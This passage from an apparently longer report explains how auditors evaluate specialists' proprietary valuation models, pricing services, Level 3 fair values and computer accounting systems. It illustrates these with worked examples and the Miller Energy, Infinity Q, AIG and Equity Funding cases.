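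The house appraisals need much less scrutiny. Suppose a bank has 2,000 home loans of about $150,000 each, on houses appraised at about $300,000. Even if one of those houses is really worth only $200,000, selling it would still repay the loan. The auditor might check a sample of loan files to confirm that qualified appraisers valued the right houses at the right time. If the bank had instead made one $40 million loan on an office block valued at $42 million, and the borrower had stopped paying, the auditor would need to examine the appraisal closely.

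The low-demand case depends on the appraisers not all making the same mistake. If they all used one program that overvalued houses whenever prices fell, the errors would occur together, probably just as borrowers began to default. The board makes a similar assumption in its oil example, where it accepts less evidence about each engineer if several qualified engineers, free of the company's influence, assess similar properties. If twenty engineers all used the same software, their separate assessments might provide much less protection than they appear to.

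Many cases fall between these two. A pension obligation may be risky and important to the auditor's conclusion, but the auditor can do less work if the actuary is experienced, belongs to a respected firm and has no other ties to the company.

The four factors do not include how difficult the model is to explain. An auditor may need more evidence for a simple spreadsheet from an employee who reports to the finance chief than for a secret model from an independent firm. Secrecy still makes the auditor's work harder because it limits the evidence available.

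### What replaces access to the model

Some commenters had asked what auditors should do when an outside specialist would not let them see a proprietary model. The PCAOB answered in the explanatory part of its release, which accompanies the standard but does not form part of it. The amendments "do not require the auditor to obtain access to proprietary models". The auditor has to obtain information to assess whether the model conforms with the accounting rules. The board gave examples of how an auditor could do this, depending on the model and the four factors:

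- learn how the model works;
- read the account of it in the specialist's report or a similar document;
- test the controls through which the company checks the specialist's work;
- examine what goes into the model and what comes out, and if necessary compare the result with that of another model.

The board offered these as alternatives, so an auditor need not do all four. Understanding the model and obtaining a written description of it both provide an account of method and assumptions (level 2 on this report's scale). Assessing inputs and output is outside testing (level 3). Testing the company's controls shows whether someone at the company checked the specialist's work properly, which is useful only if that person could have recognised an error. The list does not include reading the model's formulas or code (level 4).

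The PCAOB staff's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) acknowledges that auditors often cannot see all of a specialist's highly technical work and may know less about the field than the specialist does. In response, the staff restated the four factors and the duties to evaluate data, assumptions and methods.

An invented case shows what an alternative model can reveal. A consultant uses a secret model to value a licence that will pay a company $10 million at the end of each of the next five years. The consultant's report gives a discount rate of 8% a year and a value of $43.1 million. The auditor enters the same payments and rate into a simple spreadsheet:

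$10 million × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ÷ 0.08 = $39.9 million.

The consultant's figure is 1.08 times the auditor's, which suggests that the secret model treats each payment as arriving at the start of the year, so that every payment is worth 8% more. The auditor can ask the consultant about the timing. If the consultant corrects it and reruns the model at 10%, the answer should fall to $37.9 million, which the auditor can also check.

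This test works well because the licence is simple enough for another model to value. It would not show how the consultant's model handles a customer who pays late or goes bankrupt unless the auditor tried those cases too. Two models can also agree because they rely on the same over-optimistic sales forecast, in which case the comparison confirms only the arithmetic.

### The international rules

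International standards are similar but less detailed. They call specialists "experts", and cover the company's expert in ISA 500 and the auditor's own in ISA 620. As the PCAOB summarised it in 2018, ISA 500 requires the auditor, to the extent necessary given the significance of the work of a company's expert, to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and evaluate whether it is appropriate evidence. The IAASB has not yet finished revising its evidence standards, so auditors still work under ISA 500.

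The US standard explicitly requires the auditor to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods behind an expert's work. ISA 500 does not list these subjects. For estimates, ISA 540 states that its own requirements on them "may assist" an auditor evaluating the expert's work.

ISA 620 is more specific about the auditor's own expert. The auditor must consider whether the expert's conclusions are reasonable and agree with other evidence. The auditor must also consider the expert's assumptions and methods, and whether the source data is complete and accurate, where these matter. According to the text reproduced by Masomo Msingi, an auditor who has followed the standard and finds the expert's work adequate may accept the conclusions as evidence, but remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

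The two systems also differ on experts who are not fully objective. The American rule lets an auditor use an outside specialist who has some ties to the company if the auditor does additional work. New provisions in the international ethics code for accountants, due to take effect in December 2026, forbid using an outside expert who lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity.

### Prices bought by subscription

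An investment fund may hold thousands of bonds and derivatives, many of which rarely trade. Commissioning a separate valuation of each one would be impractical, so funds subscribe to pricing services, which send the same prices to all their customers. Auditors often buy prices from these services too. The services may not disclose exactly how they calculate a price.

The PCAOB's standard on estimates, AS 2501, has separate rules for prices from pricing services. The auditor considers whether the service has experience with the type of investment, whether its method conforms with the accounting rules, and whether the company's management can control or significantly influence the service. Many services let customers challenge a price, and the standard does not treat that alone as influence. If a company asks a service to value one investment that the service doesn't normally price, the rules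 for specialists apply instead.

The auditor needs to know more about the service's method when there is less evidence from the market:

| Where the price comes from | Additional work for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices for the identical investment in an active market | None beyond assessing the service and the relevance of its prices |
| Trades in similar investments | Evaluate how the service finds these trades, why it considers them comparable, and how it uses them |
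| No recent trades in the investment or anything similar | Evaluate the valuation method and whether the inputs are reasonable |

An auditor who gets bond prices from several services needs less information about each service's method if the bonds or very similar ones have traded recently, several services routinely price them, the inputs are generally observable in the market, and the prices are reasonably consistent. For example, if three services price a fund's bonds, with a face value of $50 million, at 98.2, 98.4 and 98.5 per $100, their valuations run from $49.1 million to $49.25 million, a range of only $150,000.

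If the three prices for a bond that had not traded were 71, 84 and 90 per 100 of face value, a holding with a face value of $50 million could be valued at anywhere from $35.5 million to $45 million. The auditor would have to choose a representative price and evaluate the method and inputs behind it, rather than average the three.

A fund may also use a broker's quote. The quote is better evidence if the broker regularly trades that type of investment, has no ties to the fund, and would have to buy or sell at the quoted price. A broker loses no money if a non-binding quote is wrong. If the quote isn't good enough evidence, the auditor has to find another source.

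For US audits outside the PCAOB's authority, the AICPA updated its rules in SAS 144, which took effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2023. CPA Practice Advisor (2021) reported that the standard covers specialists but focuses particularly on pricing services.

### Miller Energy

Some of the worst audit failures involving specialists had little to do with secret models. In late 2009, the Tennessee company Miller Energy Resources bought oil and gas interests in Alaska. According to an SEC statement in an NYU database, the company put the cost at $4.5 million and then reported the assets at $480 million. Accounting Today's *KPMG to pay $6.2M to settle audit failure charges* reports an overstatement of more than $400 million.

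In a 2015 case against Miller, the SEC said the company had relied on a report on its oil reserves that did not measure their fair value. Miller had then added $110 million for fixed assets that the report already included.

KPMG became the company's auditor in 2011 and gave an unqualified opinion on its accounts. The SEC (2017) announced that the firm would pay more than $6.2 million to settle charges over the audit. As AltsWire reported, the SEC said that KPMG did not staff the audit properly, did not adequately address facts it knew that cast serious doubt on the valuation, and missed the double counting. KPMG neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Settles With SEC Over a Giant Failure of an Audit*. The partner in charge, John Riordan, paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension from practising before the SEC, with the right to reapply after two years.

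An auditor could have found these problems without access to the engineers' model. The $4.5 million price called for a convincing explanation, although it did not prove that the valuation was wrong, since a distressed seller may accept a very low price. Comparing the reserve report with the company's list of fixed assets could have exposed the double counting. The PCAOB later used a similar problem as an example in its guidance, stating that a specialist's report will generally not be sufficient evidence of fair value if it warns that its values do not indicate fair value.

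KPMG did its audit under the old rule, which already required auditors to understand a specialist's methods and assumptions and to do more work if the findings seemed unreasonable. The 2018 amendments might have prompted a closer look at the report. But the SEC found that the audit team did not follow up on evidence it already had, and a stricter rule about models would not necessarily have changed that.

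### Infinity Q and the editable model

Infinity Q Capital Management, a New York investment firm, ran a mutual fund and a private fund that held complex derivatives. It valued many of them with a Bloomberg pricing service. In February 2021 the mutual fund stopped letting investors withdraw their money, after the SEC raised questions about its valuations. A year later the SEC charged the firm's founder, James Velissaris, with overvaluing the funds' assets by more than $1 billion. He had altered the inputs to the pricing service's model and some of the code it used to value the derivatives. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following April.

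A small change to an input could turn a loss into a gain. In a simplified, invented contract, a bank pays a fund $10,000 for every point by which a measure of market volatility ends the year above 20, and the fund pays the bank $10,000 for every point below. If volatility ends the year at 18, the fund owes the bank $20,000. If the fund's manager enters the agreed level as 15 instead of 20, the model shows that the bank owes the fund $30,000, because its arithmetic is correct but the level it was given doesn't match the contract.

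An auditor could discover the false input by comparing it with the contract. That would fail if the manager supplied a forged contract, and the US authorities said that Velissaris had given the funds' auditor altered documents. Getting the terms directly from the bank would be safer. The auditor could then enter them into a separate model, which would also reveal a code change that affected the value. The bank's own valuation would provide another check.

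The manager controlled the inputs Bloomberg used to price these derivatives, so the prices were not independent of Infinity Q, even though Bloomberg was. AS 2501 describes pricing services as organisations that routinely provide "uniform pricing information" to users. A price that depends on one customer's entries is not uniform in any useful sense, and an auditor would do better to treat it as the output of the company's own model. Most of the fraud took place before AS 2501 took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, but independence from the company was already an important test of evidence.

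### Bloomberg's single quotes

In January 2023, the SEC brought a case against Bloomberg that was unrelated to the Infinity Q derivatives. It concerned how Bloomberg described its pricing of certain bonds and other fixed-income securities. Bloomberg had told customers about methods that used market data systematically. The SEC found that, from at least 2016 to October 2022, Bloomberg had not disclosed that some prices could depend on a single piece of data, such as one broker's quote. Bloomberg paid $5 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

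The charge was about Bloomberg's disclosures, and a price based on one quote may still be accurate. But auditors who can't open a specialist's model may read a description of its method instead, and they also depend on such descriptions when they evaluate a pricing service. Bloomberg's description left out something they needed to know. An auditor might have compared Bloomberg's price for a rarely traded bond with a broker's quote and taken a match as independent confirmation. If Bloomberg had used that quote to set its price, the auditor would have counted the same evidence twice.

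## Fair values that rest on unobservable inputs

Pricing services and brokers can help an auditor only when someone outside the company will put a price on the asset. A stake in a private business or a one-off derivative contract may have no such price, so the company has to calculate a value with its own model. Under accounting rules, the result still counts as a fair value, meaning the price the company would receive if it sold the asset in an orderly transaction on the date of the accounts. The asset's value to its current owner doesn't matter. In November 2024, the SEC accused the delivery company UPS of breaking this principle, in what Mondaq calls the most significant recent accounting case about a write-down.

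### The three-level hierarchy

In 2006 the US accounting standard-setter issued FAS 157, which sorts fair values into three levels by the inputs used to measure them. The rule is now ASC 820 in the US accounting code. The international standard IFRS 13, issued in 2011, uses the same levels.

| Level | Inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Quoted prices for the identical item in an active market | Shares in a large listed company |
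| Level 2 | Other inputs that a market reveals, directly or indirectly | A bond valued from recent trades in similar bonds |
| Level 3 | At least one significant input that no market reveals | A stake in a private company valued from its forecast profits |

These levels classify inputs and are unrelated to the five levels of explanation introduced earlier. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* describes subjectivity as increasing with each level because the inputs become less reliable. A single significant input can decide the classification. If a model uses market interest and exchange rates but also the company's own estimate of future defaults, and that estimate significantly affects the result, the whole value belongs in Level 3.

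Companies must disclose more about Level 3 values than about the others. They have to describe the valuation technique, give figures for the significant unobservable inputs, and show how purchases, sales, gains and losses turned the opening balance into the closing one. US rules also require public companies to explain in words how the value would respond to a change in those inputs. IFRS 13 is stricter for financial instruments, requiring companies to quantify the effect if a reasonably possible alternative input would change the value significantly.

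Neither set of rules requires the company to publish its model. A reader might learn that a fund valued its private loans by discounting their cash flows at rates between 7% and 14%, with an average of 9.5%. This describes the method (level 2 on the scale of explanation) but doesn't give enough detail to recalculate the value of a particular loan. The auditor can normally see much more, but that does not always make the value more certain.

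### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose an investment company owns a private toll road. The road should produce $10 million of cash next year, and the company expects that amount to grow by 2% a year indefinitely. The standard formula for such an asset is

value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate).

The discount rate is the yearly return a buyer would demand. Nobody can look it up, because toll roads are rarely sold and each one is different. The company chooses 9%, but a competent valuer could defend 8% or 10%.

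| Discount rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $10 million ÷ 0.06 | $166.7 million |
| 9% | $10 million ÷ 0.07 | $142.9 million |
| 10% | $10 million ÷ 0.08 | $125.0 million |

The highest value exceeds the lowest by $41.7 million. If the auditor has set materiality at $5 million, the plausible range is about eight times as wide as the error the audit should catch. To be sure the company's figure was within $5 million of the correct value, the auditor would have to know that the correct rate was between about 8.76% and 9.25%.

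More work on the model would not reduce the uncertainty, which comes from the discount rate. The auditor could confirm the $10 million from traffic counts and toll receipts, and anyone can follow the formula. The $142.9 million is therefore fully explained, but it could still be wrong by several times materiality. Later events may not show whether it was right. An insurer eventually learns what its claims cost, but the owner of a toll road might keep it for forty years and never learn what a buyer would have paid.

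Real accounts contain many figures like this. In *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined estimates reported by public companies and found that those based on management's own models and inputs were uncertain by many times materiality. Changes in the estimates often went into net income, so figures such as earnings per share were just as imprecise. Christensen and colleagues argue that changes in accounting rules and regulation may require more assurance than any auditor can provide, and that the demands on auditors may in some cases be unrealistic. They do not doubt that audits are valuable or that auditors can use modern valuation techniques.

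For the toll road, reasonable assurance can mean that the $142.9 million figure lies in a range the evidence supports, that the company calculated it correctly, and that the accounts disclose how uncertain it is. It can't mean a high level of confidence that the figure is within $5 million of the true price. That assurance is still useful to an investor, but it is weaker than what the same audit opinion provides about the cash in the company's bank account.

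*Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) proposed that companies disclose how accurate their past estimates had been and how uncertain their current ones were. It also proposed changes to the audit and to what auditors tell the public. Under the disclosure proposal, a company that had sold six toll roads could show each road's sale price beside its last valuation. If all six had sold for about 20% less than their valuations, investors would learn more from that than from a description of the formula.

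### What AS 2501 and ISA 540 require

The PCAOB's current AS 2501 replaced three older standards with one that varies the audit work by risk, according to the SEC's record of the change. Auditors who test a company's process must find out why the company made any change of method and whether the change was appropriate. If the company knows that two methods give significantly different answers, the auditors must also evaluate its reasons for choosing one.

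The auditor then identifies the significant assumptions. The PCAOB standard's examples include assumptions for which a small change has a large effect, those open to manipulation, and those that rest on unobservable data. The toll road's discount rate fits all three descriptions. The auditor must assess whether the company has a reasonable basis for each assumption, and whether the assumption is consistent with economic conditions, market information, past experience and the assumptions behind other estimates in the same accounts. The assumptions must also be reasonable in combination, so a company should not assume higher inflation in its toll forecast than in its discount rate.

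When a financial instrument's fair value depends on significant unobservable inputs, the auditor also has to understand how the company arrived at those inputs and whether it properly considered the information available. If the company adjusted market data, the auditor considers whether buyers and sellers would generally make the same adjustment, including for risk. For the most critical estimates, the auditor must also learn how management tested the effect of changing its assumptions.

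When the evidence supports only a range of values, the auditor measures a misstatement as the distance from the company's figure to the nearest end of the range. Suppose the evidence supports any discount rate from 8% to 10%. If the company values the road at $175 million, the misstatement is $8.3 million. If it values the road at $160 million, there is no misstatement under this test, even though another company could report $130 million for the same road.

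Management can take advantage of that freedom. Suppose the company lowers its discount rate from 9% to 8.8%, and to 8.6% a year later. If the cash forecast stays at $10 million, the value rises by $4.2 million and then by $4.5 million. Each increase is below materiality and each rate is defensible, but the company has reported $8.7 million of gains without collecting any more tolls. AS 2501 therefore requires the auditor to look for bias in the estimates both individually and together, and to consider the cumulative effect of changes.

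ISA 540 similarly requires the auditor to consider whether judgements that are reasonable individually point to bias together. The auditor must also compare earlier estimates with their outcomes, or with the company's later re-estimates. The standard treats uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity as separate sources of risk, which is useful here because the toll road's value is very uncertain but not at all complex.

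Unlike AS 2501, ISA 540 has separate rules for complex models. Besides the checks on design and adjustments described earlier, it requires the auditor to establish that the calculations are accurate and follow the chosen method, that management has applied its judgements consistently, and that the data and assumptions remain intact as they pass through the model. If management has not dealt properly with the uncertainty, the auditor must ask it to do more. If its response is still inadequate, the auditor should, as far as practicable, develop an independent estimate or range.

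### AIG's default model

The insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed in September 2008, largely because of contracts whose value depended on unobservable inputs. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) had sold these contracts, called credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the debt defaults.

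The swaps that caused most of the damage covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, part of the official inquiry into the financial crisis, describes how a CDO buys a pool of assets such as mortgage securities and sells claims on the pool, ranked by priority. Holders of the top claims are paid first, and holders of the bottom claims absorb the first losses. AIGFP insured the highest-ranked claims, known as super senior.

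According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress set up to monitor the bailouts, AIGFP wrote its first swap on this type of mixed CDO in 2004. It decided to stop writing them in December 2005 because it thought mortgage lending standards had slipped, but it kept the swaps it had already sold and hedged very few of them. Some CDO managers then replaced older assets with newer, weaker ones, so part of what AIG was insuring got worse after it stopped selling. At the end of 2007, the swaps covered about $78 billion of these CDOs.

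AIGFP assessed the swaps with a model built by Gary Gorton, a finance professor, that used historical data to estimate the likelihood of default. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) reports from the auditor's papers that AIGFP designed its swaps so that the model showed no loss with 99.85% confidence, in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. The model's results went to the parent company's credit committee. Forster (2010), an AIGFP executive, testified that memos to the committee typically came with a spreadsheet listing the type, size and credit rating of each bond in the CDO. He believed this gave the committee enough information to evaluate the risk.

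The model covered only one of the three ways AIG could lose money. Buyers of the swaps could usually demand cash collateral if the insured CDO fell in value or AIG's credit rating fell. AIG also had to record the swaps at market value in its accounts. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG* reported that Gorton's models did not try to measure either risk, and that AIG knew this.

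A simplified, invented contract shows how a default model could be right and still leave the company in danger. AIG insures the top $80 million of a $100 million pool, so other investors bear the first $20 million of losses. The pool eventually loses $12 million, so AIG pays no claims. But before then, investors fear much larger losses, and the market price of the insured layer falls from $80 million to $60 million. AIG has to record a loss of about $20 million and immediately find $20 million in cash for collateral, though it may get that money back in a few years.

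Goldman Sachs, which had bought many of the swaps, demanded $1.8 billion in July 2007, according to The Independent's *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss*. In August, Joseph Cassano, who ran AIGFP, told investors that he could not see a reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose even one dollar on the swaps.

### How AIG valued the swaps

For its accounts, AIG needed a market value instead of a probability of default. It adapted the Binomial Expansion Technique, a published method that the credit-rating agency Moody's developed in 1996. The *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), from the inquiry's files, includes a transcript in which AIGFP explained the method to investors on 5 December 2007. Cassano said that AIGFP chose a public model for the valuation so that outsiders could understand it.

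The technique replaces a large pool of related securities with a smaller, imaginary pool of identical securities that default independently of one another. The number of securities in the imaginary pool is called the diversity score. A low score means the real securities tend to default together.

Suppose each imaginary security has a 10% chance of defaulting, a default wipes out its whole value, and the insurer pays if the pool loses more than 30%. With a score of 20, the insurer pays only if at least seven of the 20 securities default, and the binomial formula gives a probability of about 0.2%. With a score of 5, two defaults are enough, and the probability is about 8%. The expected loss is 10% in both cases, but the insurer is over thirty times as likely to pay in the second. The FCIC later found that mortgage securities had been much more closely related than CDO models assumed, because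 borrowers in many regions defaulted at the same time.

For most of its deals, AIG could take the scores from the trustees who administered the CDOs rather than choosing them itself. Prices were harder to find for the roughly 20,000 securities in the pools, many of which had hardly traded even in good times. AIG changed its source of prices twice in three months, as the table shows.

| Date in 2007 | Main source of prices | Fall in value before adjustments | Fall in value after adjustments |
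|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | General market data from an outside supplier | $352 million | $352 million |
| 31 October | The same data, updated with a mortgage index | $899 million | $899 million |
| 30 November | Bond prices from the CDOs' managers | $5,964 million | $1,604 million |

In November, AIG deducted $732 million for contract terms that redirected cash to the top layer when a CDO got into trouble. It also deducted $3,628 million for "negative basis", the difference between CDO prices and the prices of swaps on them.

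AIG also calculated that, under October's method, the fall in value before adjustments at the end of November would have been $2,551 million instead of $5,964 million. The same technique applied to the same swaps on the same day gave answers $3.4 billion apart because the prices came from different sources.

The final totals were much closer. After an adjustment for the redirected cash, October's method gave a fall of $1,687 million, about 5% more than the $1,604 million from the new method. But the match depended on the $3.6 billion adjustment for negative basis, which AIG abandoned two months later because the company could not measure it reliably. An auditor who compared only the totals might have taken the match as confirmation.

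### What PwC concluded

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), AIG's auditor, met the company's executives on 29 November 2007. According to PwC's notes, Cassano said the difference between bond and swap prices still had to be quantified and could be as much as 10%. The notes also record that using Goldman's valuations could cost AIG $5 billion for the quarter. Martin Sullivan, AIG's chief executive, replied that this would eliminate the quarter's profits. Afterwards, AIG's internal auditor emailed Cassano that PwC had repeated its positive comments about the valuation process.

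At the investor meeting on 5 December, Cassano estimated the total loss so far at about $1.5 billion but did not reveal the size of the adjustments. General Electric Pension Trust's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2015) alleges that PwC had already warned AIG of a potential material weakness in AIGFP's controls. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that the company could fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. The complaint also alleges that Joseph St. Denis had resigned because AIGFP excluded him from valuing the CDOs.

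People later disagreed about who had known of the $3.6 billion adjustment, and when. A PwC working paper says that AIG's senior management apparently learnt of it only in early February 2008, largely because of the audit. Cassano said he had told the executives and PwC before the December meeting, and the *AIG Statement Summary* lists several documents that support his account.

On 11 February 2008, AIG published both adjustments and announced that it would not use the negative-basis adjustment in its year-end accounts. It also announced PwC's conclusion that AIG's controls over valuing the swaps had a material weakness at 31 December 2007. AIG's share price then fell by almost 12%. At the end of the month, AIG reported a loss of about $11 billion on the swaps for 2007. PwC gave an unqualified opinion on the accounts themselves.

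The main weakness was AIG's supervision of the model. The Congressional Oversight Panel reports that AIG had too few resources to run effective controls over the model, so it was slow to assess whether outside information was relevant to the inputs. AIGFP and the parent company also did not share information properly. An auditor can find such failures by asking who checks the valuation, what they compare it with and what happens when someone disagrees. Goldman's valuations, which were much lower than AIG's, were an obvious place to start.

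### The losses

AIG had to provide more collateral as the CDOs lost value and credit-rating agencies downgraded them. The losses put pressure on AIG's own rating, and each downgrade of AIG entitled the swap buyers to more collateral. By the end of September 2008, AIG had handed over about $32 billion, or 44% of the amount the swaps insured. Of AIGFP's roughly 44,000 derivative contracts, 125 caused most of the damage.

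The US government began rescuing AIG on 16 September and eventually committed up to $182 billion. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, part of the money went to a new company that bought the insured CDOs from the swap buyers, who cancelled the swaps in return. AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, and the swaps were not the only cause. It also lost at least $21 billion on a separate business that lent out its insurers' securities and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage securities.

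Cassano told the crisis inquiry that the accounting losses differed from what AIG would have had to pay if it had kept the swaps. Some evidence supports this. AIG's first loss from a default on the insured CDOs came only in the last quarter of 2008, and was $15 million. McDonald and Paulson later followed the assets that the government-backed companies had bought, which included mortgage securities from the lending business as well as the CDOs. By September 2014, write-downs had reached almost 4% of principal, and they expected more. The assets were not as safe as Cassano had claimed, but the write-downs were far smaller than the fall in market prices during the crisis, though nobody can know how large the write-downs would have been without the rescue.

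Gerry Pasciucco, who became AIGFP's chief operating officer after the rescue, blamed the inputs and assumptions rather than the models. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought the models were also at fault, because they did not account for falling prices and demands for collateral. The two views are compatible. The valuation model was simple and public, but its output depended on prices nobody could observe, while the default model left out two of the three risks. An auditor could have checked every line of the default model's code without finding an error, because the missing risks were in the swap contracts.

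### How auditors test complex estimates

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 experienced auditors about their work on complex estimates and found that they tended to verify the parts of management's calculation one at a time instead of forming a view of the estimate as a whole. For the toll road, such auditors might have matched the traffic forecast to a consultant's report and the discount rate to a published survey without noticing that the forecast depended on a boom while the rate suited a very safe investment. The sample is small, but the finding helps explain why more thorough checking does not always expose an unreasonable figure.

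Cannon and Bedard (2017) asked auditors to describe a difficult fair value from their own work, and found that the uncertainty often exceeded materiality. This evidence from inside audits supports Christensen and colleagues' conclusion, though difficult cases naturally have the most uncertainty. Glover, Taylor and Wu (2017) surveyed experienced audit partners and found that auditors usually tested management's process for assets other than financial instruments, but made more use of independent estimates for financial instruments. This is partly because an auditor can buy a second opinion on a bond more easily than on a toll road.

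Audit firms have increasingly brought in their own valuation specialists. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* predicted that the PCAOB's 2018 amendments would change little in practice. The amendments do not make specialists more responsible for the outcome or require auditors to learn valuation, and no rule can remove the uncertainty from a fair value.

Inspectors continue to find problems. In 2019 the Journal of Accountancy cited a PCAOB briefing that identified estimates as a continuing difficulty. The failings that the board's staff listed in 2025, such as taking management's word for an assumption, are much more basic than misunderstanding a complex model.

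Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018) tested insurers' valuations in a way that needs no access to any company's model. US insurers file lists of the securities they own, with a value for each, so several insurers often report values for the same bond on the same date. They compared these values and found that insurers' own estimates tended to be higher than the values others reported. If one insurer values a bond at 94 and five others value it at about 85, the first may have better information, but its auditor should ask what that information is. The comparison works only for assets with several owners, and it would miss an error that all the insurers shared.

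## Accounting computer systems, from Equity Funding to the Post Office

A fair value depends on uncertain assumptions, but most of what an accounting computer system produces, such as sales totals, wages and records of insurance premiums, is either right or wrong. However, the system handles far more transactions than anyone could check, using programs that auditors rarely read. Since companies began moving their ledgers onto computers in the 1950s and 1960s, auditors have had to find other reasons to trust the results.

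### Around the computer or through it

*Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968) was an AICPA guide to auditing companies that used electronic data processing (EDP), as business computing was then usually called. It covered two approaches. An auditor could treat the program as a black box and compare its inputs with its outputs, which became known as auditing around the computer. Or the auditor could use the computer to test the program and its controls, which became known as auditing through the computer.

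Suppose a factory's computer calculates the weekly pay of 800 workers. An auditor working around the computer picks 30 workers, collects their time cards and contracts, and calculates their pay by hand. A worker on $5 an hour who did 41 hours, with the last hour paid at time and a half, should get 40 × $5 + $7.50 = $207.50. If the payslips match, the auditor has good evidence about ordinary weeks but doesn't know what the program would do with a time card showing 400 hours.

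To test a payroll program, an auditor working through the computer enters invented workers, including one with 400 hours and one with an employee number that doesn't exist, and checks that the program rejects them. This only works if the program is the one the factory uses every week, because a dishonest programmer could give the auditor a clean copy. Davis's guide included advice on obtaining and controlling the client's program. Neither approach would be likely to catch a hidden instruction to overpay one employee, unless that employee happened to be in the sample.

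The guide also described a third use of the computer, testing the company's records instead of its program. An auditor's own software could add up a file, select customers to write to, or compare two files that should agree. Five years later, a check like this could have exposed the fraud at Equity Funding, one of the largest in American history.

### Equity Funding's invented customers

Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles company, sold life insurance and mutual fund shares as a package. According to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), a customer might buy $1,000 of fund shares, borrow $400 against them, and use the loan to pay the year's insurance premium. Managers began inventing loans around 1964 to increase the company's reported profits, and began inventing insurance policies in 1969.

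By the end of 1972, Equity Funding's life insurance subsidiary claimed $3.2 billion of insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious. About 64,000 policies were false. *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976), by one of the accountants who audited the company after its collapse, also puts the false share at about two-thirds.

The subsidiary made money from imaginary customers by selling their policies to other insurers, called reinsurers. A reinsurer typically paid 180% of the first year's premium in return for the later premiums. The subsidiary was supposed to have already collected 100% from the customer, so it received the remaining 80% in cash. From the second year, it had to pay the reinsurer 90% of each premium, even though no customer was paying premiums.

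Suppose it invented policies with premiums of $1 million a year, and pretended that every customer renewed. It would receive $800,000 at once and owe $900,000 a year later. To raise that money the same way, it would need new false policies with premiums of

$900,000 ÷ 0.8 = $1.125 million.

The year after, it would owe 90% of $2.125 million and need another $2.39 million of false premiums. Robertson (1973), in *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, reported a fuller calculation by an insurance accountant. If the company started with $1 million of premiums, it would have had to invent policies with $250 million of life coverage by the fifth year, and over $3.7 billion in the tenth year alone.

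### How the records passed the audit

The auditors tested the company's records, but its staff controlled much of what they saw. Equity Funding had about 20,000 genuine customers for its package and claimed 50,000. To support the claim, staff gave the auditors a computer printout that listed the genuine accounts repeatedly. The printout omitted customers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit account number, so repeated numbers wouldn't look suspicious.

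The auditors chose 2,000 accounts from the printout to confirm with the customers. Someone involved in the fraud ran the sample back through the computer to find the duplicates, and replaced the duplicates' addresses with those of friends and others who would reply. If the auditors picked an account twice and asked for its documents, staff produced papers from another account with the same balance and last three digits, or forged some.

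Other tests failed in similar ways. In 1972, the life insurance subsidiary claimed to own $24 million of bonds held at a Chicago bank. Managers rented an office in Chicago under a name close to the bank's and had the auditors' letter asking the bank to confirm the holding sent there. According to the bankruptcy trustee's report, quoted by the AICPA, the auditors forgot to post the letter for several days. When it arrived, one of the managers apparently signed the confirmation and sent it back.

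Nobody wrote to the life insurance policyholders, because this was not standard practice and a senior executive, Fred Levin, had forbidden it. The accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, which was checking policies for a reinsurer, instead sent 66 letters to the salesmen and received 49 confirmations. One participant in the fraud believed the company had told its branches to confirm the policies.

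The fraud ended after Ronald Secrist, an employee the company had fired, told a state regulator and an insurance analyst about it in March 1973. The auditors then telephoned some of the supposed policyholders. They reached 35, and only six said they had the policies in the company's records. Equity Funding filed for bankruptcy in April, and investors lost $300 million, according to *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Sen, 2025).

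### The AICPA's verdict

The AICPA's committee concluded that Equity Funding was a "computer-assisted fraud" rather than a computer fraud. Managers had made the main false entries by hand. The computer saved them an enormous amount of clerical work by producing supporting records and spreading false policies across the year so they didn't all appear in one month.

The committee concluded that ordinary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and that auditors didn't need computer skills to find it. It recommended no new standards for computer records, but suggested that the AICPA consider whether auditors should sometimes confirm life insurance policies with policyholders. It also noted the problems of auditing transactions between related companies.

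The AICPA was judging its own profession's standards, and the committee did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done. But other evidence supports the committee's view. When Grosman's team arrived, the company's ledger showed about $108 million of loans to customers, while the loans in the detailed computer file added up to only $43 million. Auditors could have found the gap without reading any code by adding up the complete file and comparing the total with the ledger.

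The auditors were also too close to the company. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Weiner* (1978) records that Marvin Lichtig supervised the audit work until 1968 and then became an officer of Equity Funding. His successor, Solomon Block, had an office on the company's executive floor and did not qualify as a certified public accountant until 1973, according to Robertson. In 1975 a jury convicted both men and Julian Weiner, the partner in charge, of securities fraud.

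Before the committee reported, the AICPA had issued *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), known as SAS 3, which required auditors to understand a client's computer system well enough to identify and evaluate its essential accounting controls. It divided these into general controls, which apply to the whole computer operation, such as rules about who may change a program or open a file, and application controls, which apply to one task, such as a check that stops a payroll program from paying anyone for 400 hours.

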